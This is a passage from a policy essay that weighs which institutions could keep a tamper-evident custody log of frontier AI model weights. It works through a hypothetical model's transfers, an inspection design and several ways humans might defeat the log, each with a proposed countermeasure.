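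An evaluator may also have to become a custodian. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said in October that reproducing a test may require the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and 39 experts to list seven security risks of third-party access. They include model theft, stolen credentials and "access persistence", which would cover the backup that Heron's evaluator forgot to delete. The paper, from a project supported by Google, assigns safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both.

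An evaluator that borrows model weights should not audit its own custody of them. Attackers have already targeted the evaluator METR. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges. In May, others probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and calls both incidents near-misses.

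Commercial auditors are about to join these evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. Nobody has announced that the auditors will examine custody records, though the January standards would be an obvious place to require it. The companies will choose their own auditors, an arrangement that drew much criticism in tobacco tracing.

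### A national agency

Unlike a contractor, a government can search buildings that are not on the list, impose fines, and order every developer in the country to make entries in the ledger. It can also pay its inspectors from taxes or a compulsory fee.

The United States already does something similar for dangerous pathogens and toxins. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a national database of organisations that handle these substances. Each organisation has to declare which ones it handles, who has access and how it protects them. Inspectors verify the declarations, and key staff undergo background checks.

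McKernon and colleagues propose something less intrusive for AI, a confidential national registry run by the government. Before deploying a model, a developer would register its size, the computing power used to train it, the type and origin of its training data, its test results and a description of its security. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The registry would list models rather than copies, so it would not be a custody log. Heron's entry would be the same whether two or twenty organisations held the file.

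Two of their enforcement ideas would work well for custody logs, though. Companies that use a model would have to check that it is registered, and a developer that broke the rules would pay a percentage of its annual turnover. If cloud providers similarly refused to run any file without proof that it was in the custody log, developers would have the same reason to log files as certificate authorities have to log certificates. A fine based on turnover would also be large enough to matter, since at 1 per cent a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would pay $500 million.

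The US framework of August 2026 comes closest to giving a government custody records. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks during a 30-day review before release. The models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who accesses them and limits on employee access. The framework is voluntary and excludes open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to the framework, but that the government does not plan to publish it.

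For Heron, the log would cover very little. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the developer would probably hand over e2b6 on 2 April and wait until early May to deploy it. The log would then cover one file for a month and leave out both a41f, which was at the evaluator's office for the first few days of that month, and the engineer's copy of a41f. It is also not public who would keep the log. If officials stored the model and also recorded who opened it, they would have the same incentive as a developer to leave out their own mistakes.

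Under the June executive order that led to the framework, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill is one of three major proposals in Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none had become law by early December. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. No reported provision of the three bills requires a custody log, but evaluators with a legal right to work inside the companies would be well placed to check one.

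The main objection to a national agency is that governments want these models too. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's o3 on its own computers, so a US agency auditing custody would sometimes have to audit another part of its own government. A civilian inspector might find it hard to enter a classified machine room, and even harder to publish a complaint about what was there.

### A consortium with outside witnesses

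Developers, cloud companies and evaluators could instead set up a non-profit to run the log, as carriers and port operators did with GSBN in shipping. No single member would own the non-profit, and outside witnesses could stop the members from rewriting the log together. The non-profit could also work across borders without a treaty.

Some of the groundwork for a shared ledger exists. Several developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has set out the purpose of outside assessments. Hurel and colleagues want the industry and its evaluators to agree on common levels of access and shared security standards, and to revise both regularly. A shared ledger would need such rules to define what counts as access, though their proposal does not include one.

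A consortium has no power over companies that stay out and little over its members, who would decide how strictly to check themselves and could leave if they disliked a finding. It is therefore well suited to keeping hashes but not to inspecting developers.

### An international body

The United States and China would each be reluctant to rely on a ledger that the other's agency ran. An international body with inspectors from several countries could hold it for both, as the IAEA does for nuclear material, but no such body exists for AI.

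Scher and Thiergart consider how governments might check each other's AI work, and mostly propose tracking chips. Inspectors could visit data centres straight away, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Each data centre would also keep a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors would check that the unexplained time was too short for a forbidden training run.

This is a material balance for chip time, and it works better than one for files because nobody can copy an hour of computing. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 6.9 million hours of permitted work, only 300,000 remain, so a forbidden run that needs 5 million could not have happened there that month. Confirming the permitted work is the difficult part, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard against a state that is trying to cheat.

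A registry of chip time is not a custody log for weights either. Their closest suggestion is to use strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre, and then monitor it closely. A custody log could record each time the weights are authorised to leave.

The main objection is that a state would have to consent to foreign inspectors entering the buildings where it keeps some of its most valuable secrets, and it could expel them later. A government might also help its developer cheat. If it did, the second signature on a transfer from a national laboratory to a national developer would add no independent check.

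### Dividing the work on Heron

No candidate passes all the tests that other industries suggest for a ledger holder.

| Candidate | What it could lose if the log is accurate | Can it compel entries? | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its reputation, or a fine | Only from its staff and contractors | Its own budget |
| Cloud or chip company | A large customer | Only by refusing to run unlogged files | Its customers |
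| Auditor or evaluator | Its access | No | The developer, or donors |
| National agency | Little, unless the state holds copies | Yes, within its borders | Taxes or a compulsory fee |
| Consortium | Its members' reputations | Only from members | Members' fees |
| International body | A member state's cooperation | Only where states consent | Member states |

Splitting the six jobs makes it possible to use each party where its incentives are good. One design for Heron would work like this:

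| Job | Who does it | What that party sees |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The developer, and the receiving party for each transfer | The full entry |
| Store | The developer keeps the details; two separate operators keep hashes | Operators see only hashes and arrival times |
| Countersign | Five witnesses, of which four must sign | The log's top value and its size |
| Read | Each party to an entry, and an inspector on demand | The inspector can see everything |
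| Audit | Inspectors from a national agency | The details, and the files on the disks |
| Punish | A regulator, with appeal to a court | The inspectors' evidence |

For the evaluator's loan on 9 March, the developer sends a41f, and the evaluator's software hashes the file as it arrives. Both parties sign an entry with the time, the hash, the purpose, the machines involved and the loan's end date. The developer then hashes the entry together with a long random value, so that nobody can guess the entry from its hash, and sends only the resulting hash to the two log operators.

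Once the witnesses have countersigned both logs, the evaluator keeps the signed entry, the random value and an inclusion proof from each log. It should not load the model until it has the proofs, so that a careless developer can't send the file and forget to log the transfer.

On 20 April an inspector asks for the details. Each log has eight hashes, so the developer must produce eight entries, and each must give the right hash when combined with its random value. If the developer produces only seven, the inspector knows it is withholding one. The inspector then adds up the entries, gets five files, and visits the developer, the cloud provider and the evaluator to count the files they hold.

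The inspections need only a small staff. If eight developers each had ten sites holding their most capable models, inspectors would have 80 sites to visit. Sending two people to each site for a week, four times a year, would take 640 person-weeks, or about 14 full-time inspectors. Training and travel would add to that, and searching large data centres for unlisted copies could add much more.

### Four attempts to defeat it

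Suppose the evaluator signs a false entry saying that it deleted copy a41f on 7 April, but the copy is still on a backup tape, where only a search can find it. If the evaluator has 40 tapes and the inspector checks ten at random on each unannounced visit, the chance of finding the copy is 25 per cent in one visit and 68 per cent over four. Once the copy is found, the evaluator cannot deny having reported its deletion, because it signed the entry.

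The logs omit the engineer's copy of a41f, so the inspector's count of five files matches them. To find the sixth, the inspector needs the developer's full inventory of storage and the right to choose which storage to check, and should compare the inventory with purchase records and the cloud provider's bills. If the weights are encrypted, the log of key requests gives the inspector another chance to find the copy.

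Suppose the developer lends the evaluator a second model and they agree not to log it. The two-signature rule fails in this case, as the three locks did at Congo's mines. The inspector might notice a large transfer in network records, but those records wouldn't show a model carried on a physical drive.

Employees are the better hope for exposing a secret loan. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for checking a wide range of claims. If 20 employees know about the loan and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody will. If only two people know, the chance is about 10 per cent. The design is therefore much better at deterring a conspiracy between two organisations than one between two individuals.

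A thief who steals the evaluator's signing key could pose as the evaluator and ask to borrow Heron. The developer would send the file, both signatures would be valid, and the logs would record a normal transfer. The real evaluator would not recognise the entry, because the public logs contain only hashes.

To fix this, the developer should send each custodian a monthly statement of all the entries in its name. The evaluator would then find a loan it never requested, but perhaps four weeks after the thief took the file. To prevent the theft, the developer needs to confirm each loan through a separate channel and release the decryption key only to a machine it has already approved.

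When the evaluator discovers that its key has been stolen, it revokes the key and the revocation is entered in the log. If the theft happened on 1 April and the evaluator noticed on 15 April, its signature on the 7 April deletion is in doubt, and someone has to check that deletion again. The record of the 9 March loan is still reliable, because witnesses signed a log containing it weeks before the theft. Without the witnesses' dated signatures, everything the evaluator had ever signed would be in doubt.

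### What the log gives away

A complete log shows a thief where every copy of the model is kept. If one database held the details for all eight developers, a thief who got into it could compare 80 sites and choose the one with the weakest security. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face showed that places known to hold many models are targets. If each developer keeps its own details, a thief has to break in eight times to get them all. Inspectors could undo this protection by taking copies back to their office, so they should read the entries on site and leave with only their findings.

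A rival that serves as a witness cannot read Heron's hashed entries, but it sees the size of the log each time it signs. If the log normally grows by two entries a day and then gains 40 in a week, the rival can guess that a release is near. The developer can hide the pattern by submitting exactly 100 hashes every day, using dummies to fill the unused places. A year of these would take only 1.2 megabytes in each log. The inspector would ask the developer to open the dummies as well, because otherwise the developer could hide a real loan among them.

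Power over the developers is harder to deal with. An agency that can demand the details at any time would learn about models long before their release. It could also send inspectors every week to a company that had annoyed the government and leave favoured companies alone. This worry already features in the debate over the August framework. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook cannot work if only the companies know its contents.

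Publishing the rules would answer part of this criticism. The log could also include the inspectors' demands, so that a court or legislature could count how often they had visited each developer and ask why. Witnesses outside the government, and preferably some outside the country, would stop the agency from removing those entries. But a developer that depends on government contracts may also answer informal telephone requests that nobody would log.
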